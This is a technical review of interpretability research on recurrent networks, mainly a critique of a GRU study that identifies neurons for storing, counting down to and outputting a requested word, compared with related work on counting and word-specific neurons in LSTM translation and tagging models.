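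In the verification stage, they changed the values of the remaining neurons and checked whether the output changed as the hypothesis predicts. These are the results for the two groups that concern the word:

| Neurons changed | Change | Requested word in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| None | Intact network | 98.1 to 98.5% |
| Storing | Set to zero at T−1 | 10.7% (lyrics), 20.0% (Gutenberg) |
| Storing | Replaced, before T−1, with their values from one step earlier | 87.9% (lyrics), 83.3% (Gutenberg) |
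| Outputting | Set to zero at T | Close to 0% |
| All except outputting | Set to zero at T | 99.9% |

### Neurons that hold the word

Lee and colleagues found that, for each word, 15 to 25 per cent of the neurons in the state stored its identity, and that the same neurons did so whatever position the input specified. Their values stayed nearly constant from the step when the encoder read the word until T−1, the step before the word was due. For example, if the input specifies "moon" as word 5, the pattern for "moon" appears at t=−1 and is still there at t=4. The paper plots the storing neurons' values for the ten most common tokens, with 500 samples each, along the few directions in which they vary most. The points for each token hardly move until T−1.

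Zeroing the storing neurons tests whether the network needs them, and restoring their previous values tests whether those values stay the same. Both tests are necessary because each result alone has another explanation. Accuracy would also be high with previous values if the neurons had no effect on the output, and it would also be low with zeros if they carried the word in a form that changed at every step. Lee and colleagues found low accuracy with zeros and high accuracy with previous values, which should happen together only if the neurons are both needed and roughly constant.

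Restoring the previous values still lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the storing neurons are only roughly constant. Some may drift slowly. Others may have a second role, since Lee and colleagues report that one neuron can have several. If a neuron holds the word but also changes a little at each step to track the time, restoring its previous value would disturb the timing, and the word could arrive late. Counting late words and wrong words separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

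The drop to between 10.7 and 20.0 per cent is hard to interpret because zeroing 15 to 25 per cent of the state is a large disturbance, and the main text reports no comparison with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It also doesn't report what the network produced instead, so the errors could be wrong words in otherwise normal lines or a sign of general damage to the state.

Another experiment in the paper is a partial control. Lee and colleagues overwrote the counting neurons, about 20 per cent of the state, with the values those neurons had at earlier steps. In about 99 per cent of cases the network still produced the requested word, but later. Changing a similar share of the neurons therefore need not remove the word. But the substituted values came from the same run, and zeros may be much further from the network's normal values, so zeroing random sets of neurons would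 be a better comparison.

Removing the whole group of storing neurons was also likely to reduce accuracy because the filtering stage had already selected each one for its influence on the probability of the requested word. If the baseline for the integrated gradients was a state of zeros, which is a common choice, the filter selected neurons whose movement away from zero made the word more probable, and the ablation then set them back to zero. This isn't completely circular, because the neurons first had to help the classifier tell words apart, but a fair random comparison would draw its sets from neurons that had passed the same influence filter.

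The accuracy that remains after zeroing may reflect chance rather than a backup copy of the word. The request always comes from the real second line, so a network that received no request would still sometimes write the right word in the right place. This would happen most often with common words, which are the only words in the analysis. Without that network's accuracy for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the remaining 10.7 per cent is above chance.

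Swapping the stored words, by copying the storing neurons' values from a "moon" run into a "river" run, would be more informative than zeroing them. Zeroing shows that the network needs these neurons to produce the requested word, but a successful swap would show that their values determine which word it produces. Lee and colleagues describe no such swap in the main text. They rely on the classifier and integrated gradients to support their claim that the storing neurons specify a particular word.

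### What keeps the values constant?

The storing neurons could stay constant because their update gates remain close to 1 or because the rest of the network keeps supplying the same values. A word due at position 13 has to be stored from t=−1 to t=12, which takes 13 updates. If the network did not resupply the value, an update gate of z = 0.9 would leave only about a quarter of it by the end.

Lee and colleagues discuss the reset gates of the storing neurons, but their main text gives no update-gate values for them, so it's unclear which of the two ways their network uses. A GRU can learn to keep a neuron's value constant with its update gate. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens and inspected the update gates while the networks read the input. In a network with 1,024 neurons, the gates of individual neurons switched sharply from overwriting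 the neuron's value to keeping it, and did so at different steps for different neurons. This is the closest independent evidence for neurons that store a token by keeping their values constant.

In the repeating network, the same neurons froze at the same step for every input, so a neuron's role depended on when a token arrived, not on which token it was. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, describe a separate group of storing neurons for each word. However, they searched for each word's group with a separate classifier, so finding separate groups doesn't by itself rule out a common set of neurons that can hold any word.

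Network size also affects how a GRU stores tokens. A network with only 64 neurons learned the same repeating task without freezing separate neurons. Its gates closed gradually and all together. A GRU can therefore remember tokens without a distinct group of neurons that stays fixed.

### From storage to output

The whole state of a GRU feeds into the output layer at every step, but the stored word has to affect the logits at step T and not before. Lee and colleagues use the GRU equations to explain how this can happen. The outputting neurons must change a lot between T−1 and T, or the word would have appeared one step early, so their update gates must be near 0 at step T. Their new values must also depend on the stored word, so the reset gates of the storing neurons must be well above 0 to let the stored values enter the proposal.

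To see the size of the effect, suppose a storing neuron stays at 0.9 and has a weight of 3 in the proposal for an outputting neuron. The outputting neuron is currently at −0.3, and all other inputs are zero.

```
before the word is due (r = 0.1, z = 0.95):
    proposal  = tanh(0.1 × 0.9 × 3)           =  0.26
    new value = 0.95 × (-0.3) + 0.05 × 0.26   = -0.27

at step T (r = 0.9, z = 0.05):
    proposal  = tanh(0.9 × 0.9 × 3)           =  0.98
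    new value = 0.05 × (-0.3) + 0.95 × 0.98   =  0.92
```

The storing neuron has the same value in both cases, and only the gates differ. According to Lee and colleagues, the triggering neurons change the gates at the right moment. The outputting neuron then jumps from about −0.3 to 0.92, which would greatly raise the logit of "moon" if that word had a large positive output weight.

This explains how a word can leave storage, but not why the storing neurons don't raise its logit before then. They may have small output weights for the word they store, or other neurons may cancel their effect. Multiplying each storing neuron's value by its output weight for the word would distinguish these two explanations without any new training.

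### Neurons that produce the word

Lee and colleagues identified the outputting neurons by computing each neuron's contribution to the logit of the requested word at step T and keeping those with the largest contributions, about 20 per cent of the state. The values of these neurons tended to be close to −1 or +1, the limits of a GRU's range, so each contributed nearly as much as its weight allowed.

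When Lee and colleagues zeroed this group just before the output layer, the network almost never wrote the requested word. When they kept the group and zeroed the other 80 per cent, it wrote the word in 99.9 per cent of cases. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that one-fifth of the neurons produce the word, because the logit is the sum of the neurons' contributions. Removing the largest contributions has to lower the logit, and removing all the others removes every contribution that was reducing it.

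The same selection would give similar results in a network with no specialised neurons at all. For example, suppose a state has 1,000 neurons, each at −1 or +1, and the output weights for 20,000 words are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any chosen word, the 200 neurons that contribute most to its logit add about 1.4 each, or 280 in total. For every other word, the contributions of those 200 neurons mostly cancel out, leaving a sum roughly 14 above or below zero. Even the highest of the 20,000 sums would usually be only about 57. If we zero the other 800 neurons, the network therefore outputs the chosen word, whichever it is. If we zero the 200 instead, the word's logit falls far below those of many other words.

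Ten neurons would be enough in this imaginary network. The 10 largest contributions to a word add up to about 27, while its best competitor gets about 13 from the same neurons. So even a much smaller group than the one Lee and colleagues found would not prove specialisation if they had chosen it this way.

The score of 99.9 per cent fits this explanation, because it is higher than the accuracy of the intact network. Zeroing four-fifths of the state apparently corrected some of the network's mistakes. That could happen because the selection keeps only neurons that favour the requested word and discards those that favoured a competitor. (It is also possible that Lee and colleagues ran this test only on cases where the intact network had succeeded.)

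A simple control would show how much of the result comes from the selection. During a run that requests "moon", one could keep the 20 per cent of neurons that contribute most to "river" and zero the rest. If the network then writes "river", keeping a word's top contributors can produce that word even when the state wasn't about to produce it. To test whether a fixed group of neurons produces "moon" each time, one could choose its outputting neurons in some runs and check whether the same neurons supply most of its lead over competing words in others.

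There is little doubt that outputting neurons exist, because the output layer adds up contributions from all neurons, and some must contribute most to the output word's logit. The ablation doesn't establish that these neurons specialise in the word, or that one-fifth of the state is a meaningful boundary. Selecting neurons by their contribution to a single logit also includes those that raise the logits of many words equally and so have no effect on which word the model produces.

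The storing and outputting groups can also overlap. Lee and colleagues found neurons that stored a word until T−1 and then helped to output it at T, so the names describe what a neuron does at a given step. At the end, some information about the word may move to other neurons, and some may stay in neurons whose values change to a form the output layer can use.

### Would another network store words in the same way?

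No independent group appears to have published a replication of this experiment. The closest is Lee (2020), a master's thesis by the preprint's first author, supervised by one of the preprint's other authors. It studied a GRU autoencoder, a network that reads a sentence and then reproduces it, so every word has an assigned position. The thesis reports "storage neurons" for the words and "count-down neurons" for the positions. A similar division between word and timing appeared in this second task, but the search followed the same stages, from a classifier to changes in neuron values, so a flaw in the method could have affected both studies.

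The thesis also considers why the storage neurons hold their values until T−k, k steps before the word is due, and then begin to change. In the preprint, the values hold until T−1. If k was greater than 1 in the autoencoder, its stored values began to change earlier, perhaps because it had to prepare several words in succession.

A recurrent network can remember a word while moving it through its state. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) derives a solution of this kind for a repeating task. The state contains a series of slots, each a separate linear subspace, and at every step the recurrent weights copy the content of each slot into the one before it. The content of the first slot goes to the last, which is the only one that the output weights read. With four slots, the third item starts in slot 3, moves to slot 2 and then slot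 1, and reaches slot 4 at the third step, when it is due. Because the movement also determines when each item is output, this design needs no separate counting neurons.

The experiment that restored previous values is good evidence that Lee and colleagues' network doesn't use moving slots. In a network with moving slots, restoring a slot's previous content would replace the item that had just arrived with the one that had just left. Accuracy should then collapse, but it stayed above 83 per cent.

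But a different network might well have learned to store a word in activity that changes over time. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) examined more than 35,000 trained recurrent networks and found two ways of maintaining short-term memory. Some networks used slow points, where the state hardly changes from one step to the next. Others used limit cycles, in which the state travels round a closed loop. The storing neurons in Lee and colleagues' study keep nearly constant values, which looks more like the slow-point mechanism.

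Small changes to the task, such as adding a period after the network's response, could alter which of the two solutions was more common. In the task of Lee and colleagues, the network usually has to keep writing after the requested word, so even a version in which that word always came last might produce a different kind of storage.

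## How does the network know when to output the word?

The storing neurons can't determine when the word is output, because their values barely change until the step before it. The tokens fed back to the decoder also have little effect on the timing, so some other part of the hidden state has to track the time.

Lee and colleagues' network times the output word by counting down. Researchers had already seen counting in recurrent translation models, which have to output the end-of-sequence token at the right time in every sentence.

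### Counting the words of a translation

Older statistical translation systems tended to produce sentences that were too short, so their builders added a separately tuned length bonus. Recurrent networks produced translations of the right length without one. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) investigated the reason in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*.

They first trained an LSTM with only four neurons to copy strings of up to nine letters, each an "a" or a "b". One neuron's memory cell counted the letters, falling by about 1 for each letter the encoder read and rising by about 1 for each letter the decoder wrote. After the encoder read seven letters, for instance, the cell's value might be −6.99. When it returned to zero, the probability of the end-of-sequence token rose sharply and the network stopped. The other neurons mostly recorded content, such as the number of b's minus the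 number of a's.

The network's mistakes reflect this separation of length from content. On new strings of up to 14 letters, it sometimes confused an "a" with a "b" but never got the length wrong. On much longer strings, the count drifted because the steps were not exactly 1, and the network copied 28 b's as 27.

Shi and colleagues then examined a full translation model, an LSTM with two layers of 1,000 neurons trained on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the number of words read so far from the encoder's cell values. Its R², the share of the variation in the word count that it explained, was 0.990 in the first layer and 0.981 in the second. The best single neuron in the second layer, number 109, reached 0.894 alone and 0.936 together with number 334, and a set of seven reached 0.955. The count was more spread out than in the four-neuron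 network, although a few neurons contained most of it.

The regression covers only the encoder, so it shows that the network records how much it has read, but not what makes it stop writing. For the decoder, the evidence is a plot of neurons 109 and 334 during one sample sentence. The probability of the end-of-sequence token rises abruptly at the end, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 0.998. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two neurons contribute to the decision to stop but don't work as a simple switch. They never altered either neuron to see whether the sentence would end sooner or later. A translation can also differ in length from its source, so a count of source words can't determine the stopping point by itself.

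Counting can also determine when a network stores a word. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, trained LSTMs to read a sequence of fixed length and then name its middle token. In a network with 100 neurons and sequences of 300 tokens, the cell state as a whole predicted the number of tokens read with an R² of 0.998, and two neurons reached 0.919 and 0.901 alone. In the example they plot, both neurons rise in a straight line up to the middle token and then fall to nearly zero. (The two R² values presumably cover only the rise. A neuron that climbed for half the sequence and then stayed at zero would score about 0.2 over the whole of it.)

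This pattern is consistent with a simple strategy in which the network counts to the middle, clears the cells, stores the token, and holds it until the end. As in the translation study, though, the evidence is correlational. A network whose architecture allows it to count also may not learn to do so, depending on its training data. Networks trained on English text learned the task for 300 tokens, while networks trained on tokens drawn uniformly at random failed beyond 10, even with many more neurons.

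### A countdown to the requested word

To find neurons that track the time left, Lee and colleagues labelled each hidden state with T−t, the number of steps until the word is due. For example, a state at step 3 with the word due at step 5 and a state at step 4 with the word due at step 6 are both labelled 2. They then applied a classifier, feature selection and integrated gradients in the same order as for the storing neurons. This selected about 20 per cent of the neurons for each word, which they called the counting neurons.

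When the encoder reads the requested position T at t=0, the values of these neurons drop sharply, and they drop further for a larger T. They then rise by a nearly constant amount at each step, whatever T is, until they reach about the same high value one step before the word is due. Some neurons do the reverse, starting high and falling.

As an illustration, take a counting neuron that rises by 0.3 at each step and has to reach 0.9:

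```
step t             0     1     2     3     4     5     6
word due at 7    -0.9  -0.6  -0.3   0.0   0.3   0.6   0.9
word due at 5    -0.3   0.0   0.3   0.6   0.9
```

The neuron takes six steps from −0.9 and four from −0.3. In both runs, a value of −0.3 means the word is five steps away, so the neuron tracks the time remaining rather than the time elapsed. Steps of 0.3 leave room for only seven positions, so fitting the study's 13 positions into the same range would require steps of 0.15.

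If this account is right, returning the counting neurons to earlier values should delay the word. Lee and colleagues replaced these neurons' values at step t with their values from step t−k, left all other neurons alone, and checked whether the network output the word exactly k steps late.

They also looked for neurons that signal when the network is about to output the word. They trained a classifier to distinguish the state at T−1, the step before the output, from earlier states, and found that 15 to 25 per cent of the neurons change dramatically at that step. To test these "triggering neurons", they took a word due at step 6, copied the neurons' values from step 5 into an earlier step, and checked whether the word appeared early.

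| Neurons overwritten | Expected shift of the word | Lyrics | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 step late | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Counting | 2 steps late | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Counting | 3 steps late | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Triggering | 1 step early | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| Triggering | 2 steps early | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Triggering | 3 steps early | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Triggering | 4 steps early | 84.1% | 90.4% |

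The delays are the best causal evidence in the study, because general damage to the state would rarely move the word by exactly the predicted number of steps. The result also makes a second, independent copy of the count unlikely. The other 80 per cent of the neurons still had their normal values, so a copy among them would have shifted the word back towards its original position. The success rates are higher than the intact network's accuracy of about 98 per cent, so the test probably included only runs in which the word was on time before the intervention.

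Moving the word to an earlier step works less reliably the further it has to move, at least on the lyrics. This may be because the values from step 5 fit less well with the rest of the state at each earlier step, from step 4 back to step 1.

It's less clear that the triggering neurons are a separate group. The counting neurons reach their extreme values at T−1, so a classifier trained to recognise that step would probably select them too. Lee and colleagues say the groups may overlap, but don't say by how much in their main text. If the overlap is large, copying the triggering neurons forward mostly just moves the countdown to its end. Repeating the test with no counting neurons in the set would settle this.

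The paper's summary also gets the order of events slightly wrong. It describes the counting neurons as reaching their extremes and activating the triggering neurons in the same step, T−1. But a GRU computes every new value from the previous state, so neurons can't affect each other within a step. Either the triggering neurons respond to the count at T−2, one step before it reaches its extreme, or some neurons belong to both groups.

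### How the end of the countdown opens the gates

Lee and colleagues propose that the triggering neurons release the stored word by lowering z for the outputting neurons and raising r for the storing neurons. Since the input tokens hardly matter for timing, they simplified the gate equations by dropping the inputs and the constants:

```
z_T = σ(U_z h_(T-1))
r_T = σ(U_r h_(T-1))
```

Each gate now depends only on a weighted sum of the old state. The gate is 0.5 when the sum is zero, lower when it is negative and higher when it is positive. With every neuron except the triggering neurons set to zero, the sums for the outputting neurons' update gates were negative, which pushes z towards 0. A similar experiment showed that the triggering neurons raise r for the storing neurons.

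They also did the reverse, masking the triggering neurons and keeping the rest. For the token "i", the average gate values were:

| Gate | Triggering neurons intact | Triggering neurons masked |
|---|---|---|
| z of the outputting neurons | 0.067 | 0.410 |
| r of the storing neurons | 0.860 | 0.594 |

When z is 0.067, an outputting neuron's new value is about 7 per cent of its old value plus 93 per cent of the proposal. When z is 0.410, these weights are 41 and 59 per cent. The fall in r reduces a storing neuron's contribution to the proposals from 86 per cent of its stored value to 59 per cent.

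In the earlier example, a storing neuron at 0.9 has a weight of 3 in the proposal for an outputting neuron that starts at −0.3. The intact gate values raise the outputting neuron to 0.90, but the masked values together raise it to only 0.42, so its contribution to the word's logit is less than half as large.

Masking any group of neurons will tend to pull the gates towards 0.5, and the main text reports no comparison with random groups. A z of 0.067 corresponds to a sum of about −2.6. As a rough estimate, removing a random fifth of the neurons would shrink this sum by a fifth on average, raising z to about 0.11. The observed 0.410 is far higher, so the triggering neurons seem to influence these gates much more than a random group of the same size would. However, "i" is the only token with figures in the main text. The filtering stage also favoured neurons that affect the output, and neurons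 at T−1 can do so only through the next step's gates and proposals.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that the triggering neurons hold the word back at earlier steps. Masking doesn't test this, because a neuron set to zero neither opens nor closes the gate. The figures for "i" show how it could work. For a hypothetical neuron with the average values, the triggering neurons contribute about −2.3 to the sum for z. If their values before T−1 had the same size and the opposite sign, z would be about 0.87 and r about 0.26. The outputting neurons would then keep most of their old values and receive little of the stored word. Recording the gate values at those earlier steps would show whether this happens.

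### Can a GRU count?

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) had argued that LSTMs count easily and GRUs do not. An LSTM has one gate for how much of the old cell value it keeps and another for how much of a proposed value it adds. If both gates are at 1, a proposed value of 1 raises the cell by exactly 1, and a proposed value of −1 lowers it by 1. Training can reach and maintain these extreme values without fine adjustment, and the cell can grow without limit. The copying network with four neurons had learned to count in almost exactly this way.

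In a GRU, one gate, z, controls both how much of its old value a neuron keeps and how much of the proposed value it adds, and every neuron's value stays between −1 and 1. Counting within that range requires intermediate gate values that change with the count. Suppose z is fixed at 0.92 and the proposed value at 1. A neuron at −0.9 then rises by 0.15 in one step, but a neuron at 0 rises by 0.08 and a neuron at 0.75 by only 0.02. For the neuron at 0.75 to rise by 0.15, z would have to fall to 0.4.

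Lee and colleagues write that a constant step is not hard to achieve, but they don't explain how their network achieves it. Their plot shows averages over the counting neurons, so the network may use an easier solution, in which the neurons switch one after another. If 12 neurons switched from −0.9 to 0.9, one at each step, their average would rise by 0.15 per step although no neuron took an intermediate value. This would also fit their reply to Weiss and colleagues that a GRU can count even when no individual neuron correlates strongly with the count. Plotting the neurons separately would show whether each one changes gradually or switches at a single step.

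Weiss and colleagues also tested their argument by training networks of ten neurons to recognise strings of n a's followed by exactly n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256. The GRU failed within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n exceeded 38. The LSTM classified 100 per cent of random test strings correctly, and the GRU 87 per cent. Only the LSTM had a clear counting neuron.

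These results are compatible with the countdown, because Weiss and colleagues accept that a GRU can learn to count up to a bound it has seen in training. The placement task stays within such a bound. The input gives the position as a token, so the network only has to count down, and every position that can be requested has a token the network has learned.

The placement task also needs much less precision, so a GRU that fails at 38 could still handle 13 positions. With 13 positions between −0.9 and 0.9, neighbouring values are 0.15 apart and the countdown lasts at most 12 steps. A single neuron could be off by about 0.006 in the same direction at every step before its value was closer to the wrong position. For 100 a's and 100 b's, the values would be 0.018 apart and the count would last 200 steps, so the tolerable error would be about 140 times smaller.

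The analysis stops at thirteen, but that is probably not the network's limit. A quarter of the data lies beyond thirteen, and if the overall accuracy of 98 per cent covers the full datasets, the network also placed most of the later words correctly.

### Moving a count from one run to another

Bounded counting explains how both results can be true, but not how a GRU represents the count. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) studied this in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, using a task that isolates counting. The network reads 1 to 20 tokens followed by a marker, then has to write the same number of response tokens and stop. GRUs and LSTMs both learned this with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the training data never labelled any quantity with a number.

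Instead of selecting neurons, they searched for directions in the hidden state. They trained a matrix Q that rotates the state into new coordinates, each a weighted mixture of neurons, and then copied some of these coordinates from a source run into a target run:

```
h_new = Q⁻¹ [ (1 - D) Q h_target + D Q h_source ]
```

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each one to leave alone. If the target run has eight responses left to write and the source run has three, a successful copy makes the network write three more and stop. A trial counts as correct only if every remaining token is right, including the end-of-sequence token. Because Q is trained to produce this result, accuracy is measured on new pairs of runs.

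Some networks read one kind of token and wrote another. In these networks, the copies worked better for a single count, which goes up during reading and down during writing, than for separate counts of the tokens read and written. The network stops when this single count returns to zero, as in the copying network of Shi and colleagues. GRUs can evidently also learn this solution, at least for counts up to 20.

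In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons correlated closely with the count, but copying both transferred the count in only 39.9 per cent of trials, and the errors followed no pattern such as being off by one. Copying a single direction that drew on all the neurons succeeded in 82.6 per cent. These results weaken the case for the counting neurons in the translation and memorisation studies, which relied on correlation alone. They are easier to reconcile with the delays that Lee and colleagues produced by overwriting a fifth of the state at once, because a group of neurons that size could contain most of such a direction.

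The copies failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. One would expect this if the network stores the count as a continuous quantity with limited precision, a weakness that Weiss and colleagues predicted for GRUs. Part of the reason may be that the network gets more training on small counts, since it passes through them every time it counts to 20.

When a small change to the task made the tokens to read and the tokens to write identical, copying rotated coordinates worked poorly, and GRUs learned a different solution. In one such GRU, the state moved along a line while the network read, then jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again. Its speed and stopping point depended on the count. In the countdown to a requested word, by contrast, the starting point depends on T, but the speed and end point don't.

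Grant and colleagues could still transfer the count in these GRUs, with over 95 per cent accuracy, by replacing the rotation with a more flexible linear mapping. But that mapping worked equally well for two separate counts, so its success doesn't show which solution the network uses. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) copied number information between separately trained networks and also found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. A GRU trained to time its words in another setting may therefore lack the kind of countdown that Lee and colleagues describe.

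## Does a single neuron ever stand for a single word?

In the GRU that places requested words, single-word neurons can account for at most a small part of how words are stored. Lee and colleagues analysed 50 words and found that about 20 per cent of the neurons stored each one. The average neuron therefore helps store about ten words, and its value alone can't determine which of them the network will output.

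Even if neurons serve ten words on average, some could serve only one. In the most extreme case, 82 per cent of the neurons would serve one word each and the other 18 per cent would serve all 50. Less than 2 per cent of the neurons in the state would then serve any given word alone, and more than nine-tenths of that word's group would be shared neurons. If the groups were random, only about one neuron in 5,600 would serve exactly one word. Lee and colleagues say that each word has its own groups and that groups may overlap, but they don't report the overlap between words in their main text.

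The calculation depends on the group sizes, which a stricter cut-off would have reduced. If each group were only 2 per cent of the state, all 50 could be separate. But the network's vocabulary has 20,000 tokens, and recurrent networks usually have far fewer neurons than tokens, so each token can't have its own neuron. Combinations of neurons can represent many more words. If each neuron has two reliable values, six neurons can distinguish 64 words, and 15 can distinguish 32,768.

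Researchers looking for more specialised neurons in other recurrent networks have found single neurons that respond to conjunctions, months, verb tense, and singular or plural subjects. None of the studies below reports a neuron that stands for one output word.

### Neurons for the word just read

Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM networks with attention on documents from the United Nations. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. The analysis covers the 500 neurons in the top layer of the encoder, so a "word" here is the English word the network has just read rather than the word it is about to write.

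The researchers ranked the neurons by how well they matched neurons in the other networks. To test the ranking, they set neurons to zero in the encoder's state for every source word before the decoder translated. They measured the effect in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Erasing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. A tenth of the neurons therefore carried much of the information the decoder needed, although not all of that information was about words.

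In an English–Spanish network, the identity of the current word explained 94 per cent of the variance of neuron 260, and its position in the sentence explained less than 1 per cent. For neuron 464, the word explained 10 per cent and the position 92 per cent. How many neurons of each kind appeared among the top ten depended on how the ranking compared networks:

| Ranking method | What it looks for | Top ten in which the word explains more than the position |
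|---|---|---|
| Minimum correlation | Single neurons with a close match in every other network | 2 |
| Maximum correlation | Single neurons with a close match in at least one other network | 6 |
| Regression | Single neurons that all the neurons of another network together can predict | 7 |
| SVCCA | Directions, each a combination of neurons, that two networks share | 9 |

Methods that combine neurons recover more information about word identity than methods that examine neurons one at a time. Bau and colleagues infer that networks often distribute information about the current word over several neurons, while position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent. The regression result is consistent with this inference. If a neuron in one network depends only on the current word, its activation can be predicted from another network's 500 neurons as long as they jointly identify the word,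 even if none does so alone.

Removing five of the top SVCCA directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, nearly as much as removing 50 top-ranked neurons. Most of those directions identified particular words or small sets of words.

Even when the output word explains 94 per cent of a neuron's variance, the neuron does not necessarily stand for a single word. Neuron 260 responds to "and", "or", "well" and "addition", the last two presumably from the phrases "as well as" and "in addition". Other neurons respond to prepositions, to verbs of equivalence such as "is", "become" and "constitute", or to expressions that mean "in other words", such as "namely" and "i.e.".

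Bau and colleagues list the top 20 neurons from each of the three single-neuron rankings, 40 different neurons in all, and describe none of them as responding to just one word. The only single-word entry in their catalogue is an SVCCA direction that detects "the". They labelled the neurons by looking at plots of their activity and couldn't interpret some of them, so they may have missed a single-word neuron. There could also be one among the 460 neurons outside the lists.

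### Changing the output through one neuron

Encoder neurons can still affect the output word. Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that predicted a property of the Spanish word corresponding to each English word, such as its tense. They then set the most predictive neurons to new values on the line through their average activations for the two tenses, and let the decoder translate. They counted a trial as a success if the corresponding Spanish word had the new property.

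| Property changed | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Tense, present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The tense neuron had more influence than its success rate suggests. Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 changed to the present and only 85 stayed in the past. Most of the rest corresponded to a word with no tense, although some may have had no tense before the change either. Overall translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points at the best success rate.

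Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are harder to change because the network distributes them over more neurons. Another possible explanation for gender is that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder can change it only by choosing a different noun, whereas it can change tense by using another form of the same verb. In their examples, the feminine "partes" (parties) became the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties, and "cuestiones" (questions) became "temas" (topics). Changing five gender neurons may fail because the rest of the state still specifies the original noun.

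One neuron did carry information about the gender of the coming Spanish noun. Neuron 269 was strongly positive for "islands", "activities" and "measures", which are feminine in Spanish, and strongly negative for "states", "principles" and "aspects", which are masculine. English doesn't mark gender on these nouns, so the encoder must have learned it because the decoder needs it. The neuron narrows the output word only to one of two very large classes.

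In the published examples, Bau and colleagues got the present tense by setting a neuron to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, so the decoder never received such extreme values in training. These examples show that one neuron can force a change of tense, but not that the network normally relies on that neuron alone. The Spanish example is more convincing because a value of 0 was enough.

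### Two neurons for months, dozens for nouns

The number of neurons involved also depends on the type of word. Dalvi and colleagues compared closed classes, which have a small, nearly fixed membership, with open classes such as nouns and verbs. They trained linear probes on the encoders of translation networks similar to those of Bau and colleagues, but with 2,000 neurons. For each class, they counted how many of the top neurons made up a quarter of the total size of the probe's weights.

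The models used only a couple of neurons to represent months. They used fewer than ten each for full stops, adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions, but several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Place names were also spread across many neurons. Articles and conjunctions were concentrated in far fewer neurons than verbs.

Part of this difference may come from the labels rather than the network. A probe for months has to separate only 12 words, which occur in similar contexts, from all other words, while a probe for nouns has to find something common to thousands of words with different meanings and uses. The noun probe might need dozens of neurons even if the network stored each noun in the same way as each month.

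The month neurons also don't stand for single words. Of the ten words that most activated neuron 1925, nine were months, and the other was "presidential". Neuron 1960 responded to negative words such as "no", "nothing" and "neither", and neuron 1590 to numbers such as 50, 10 and 51. A neuron like 1925 can distinguish "July" from "river", but distinguishing "July" from "August" would require either reliably different values of this neuron for the two months or information from other neurons.

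In the translation networks, erasing the 50 neurons that ranked highest for agreement between networks, 2.5 per cent of the total, lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered it by only 0.5. The neurons that best revealed a word's part of speech were not the most important ones for translation, since erasing neurons in order of that ranking did less damage than erasing them in order of agreement between networks.

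Neurons ranked well below the top also carried information about part of speech. With all 2,000 neurons, the probe for English scored 93.5 per cent. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained it on only a tenth of the neurons, it scored 89.1 per cent with the top tenth and 80.6 per cent with the bottom tenth. Giving each word its most common tag scores 91.6 per cent, which is higher than both of these scores, so the probe may have scored well mostly by recognising common words. If so, even the bottom tenth of the neurons contained a good deal of information about which word the encoder had just read.

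Information was more localised in the same study's LSTM language models than in its translation networks. Averaged over all properties, the top tenth of neurons in the language models scored 25.5 percentage points higher than the bottom tenth, compared with 12.8 points in the translation networks. Dalvi and colleagues note that the models' designs could explain this difference, because the translation encoders read each sentence in both directions and the language models in only one.

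### Neurons for output labels

The closest evidence about outputs comes from Xin, Lin and Yu's *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019). They trained an LSTM with 50 neurons to find names in text. For each word, the network outputs one of nine labels. Eight of them mark the first word or a later word in the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, and the ninth marks words outside names.

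As with word scores, a neuron's contribution to a label is its value times its weight. Xin and colleagues measured how much this contribution rises when the network outputs the label:

```
sensitivity_(i,j) = average of h_i W_(i,j) when the model outputs label j
                    - average of h_i W_(i,j) when it outputs another label
```

With the subtraction, a neuron that always contributes the same amount to a label scores zero. Lee and colleagues did not make this correction when they chose their outputting neurons.

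Some neurons were highly specialised. Neuron 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 for the first word of a miscellaneous name and no more than 0.18 for any other label. Others were sensitive to several labels. Neuron 17 had a sensitivity of 1.17 for the first word of a place name and 1.29 for later words of a miscellaneous name. Neuron 7 had a sensitivity of no more than 0.10 for any label. Every label had several sensitive neurons, so even a specialised neuron was not the only one sensitive to its label.

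Xin and colleagues then set the neurons to zero one at a time, in order of their sensitivity to one label, and tested the network on new text. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than accuracy on the other labels. This comparison is a useful control, which the GRU study lacked, because removing the neurons might have reduced accuracy on every label equally. Some neurons had two roles. Neuron 38 ranked highly both for the first word of a place name and for later words in an organisation's name, and removing it reduced accuracy on both.

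Overall accuracy changed little, partly because most words in news text aren't names. This doesn't mean the removed neurons were unimportant.

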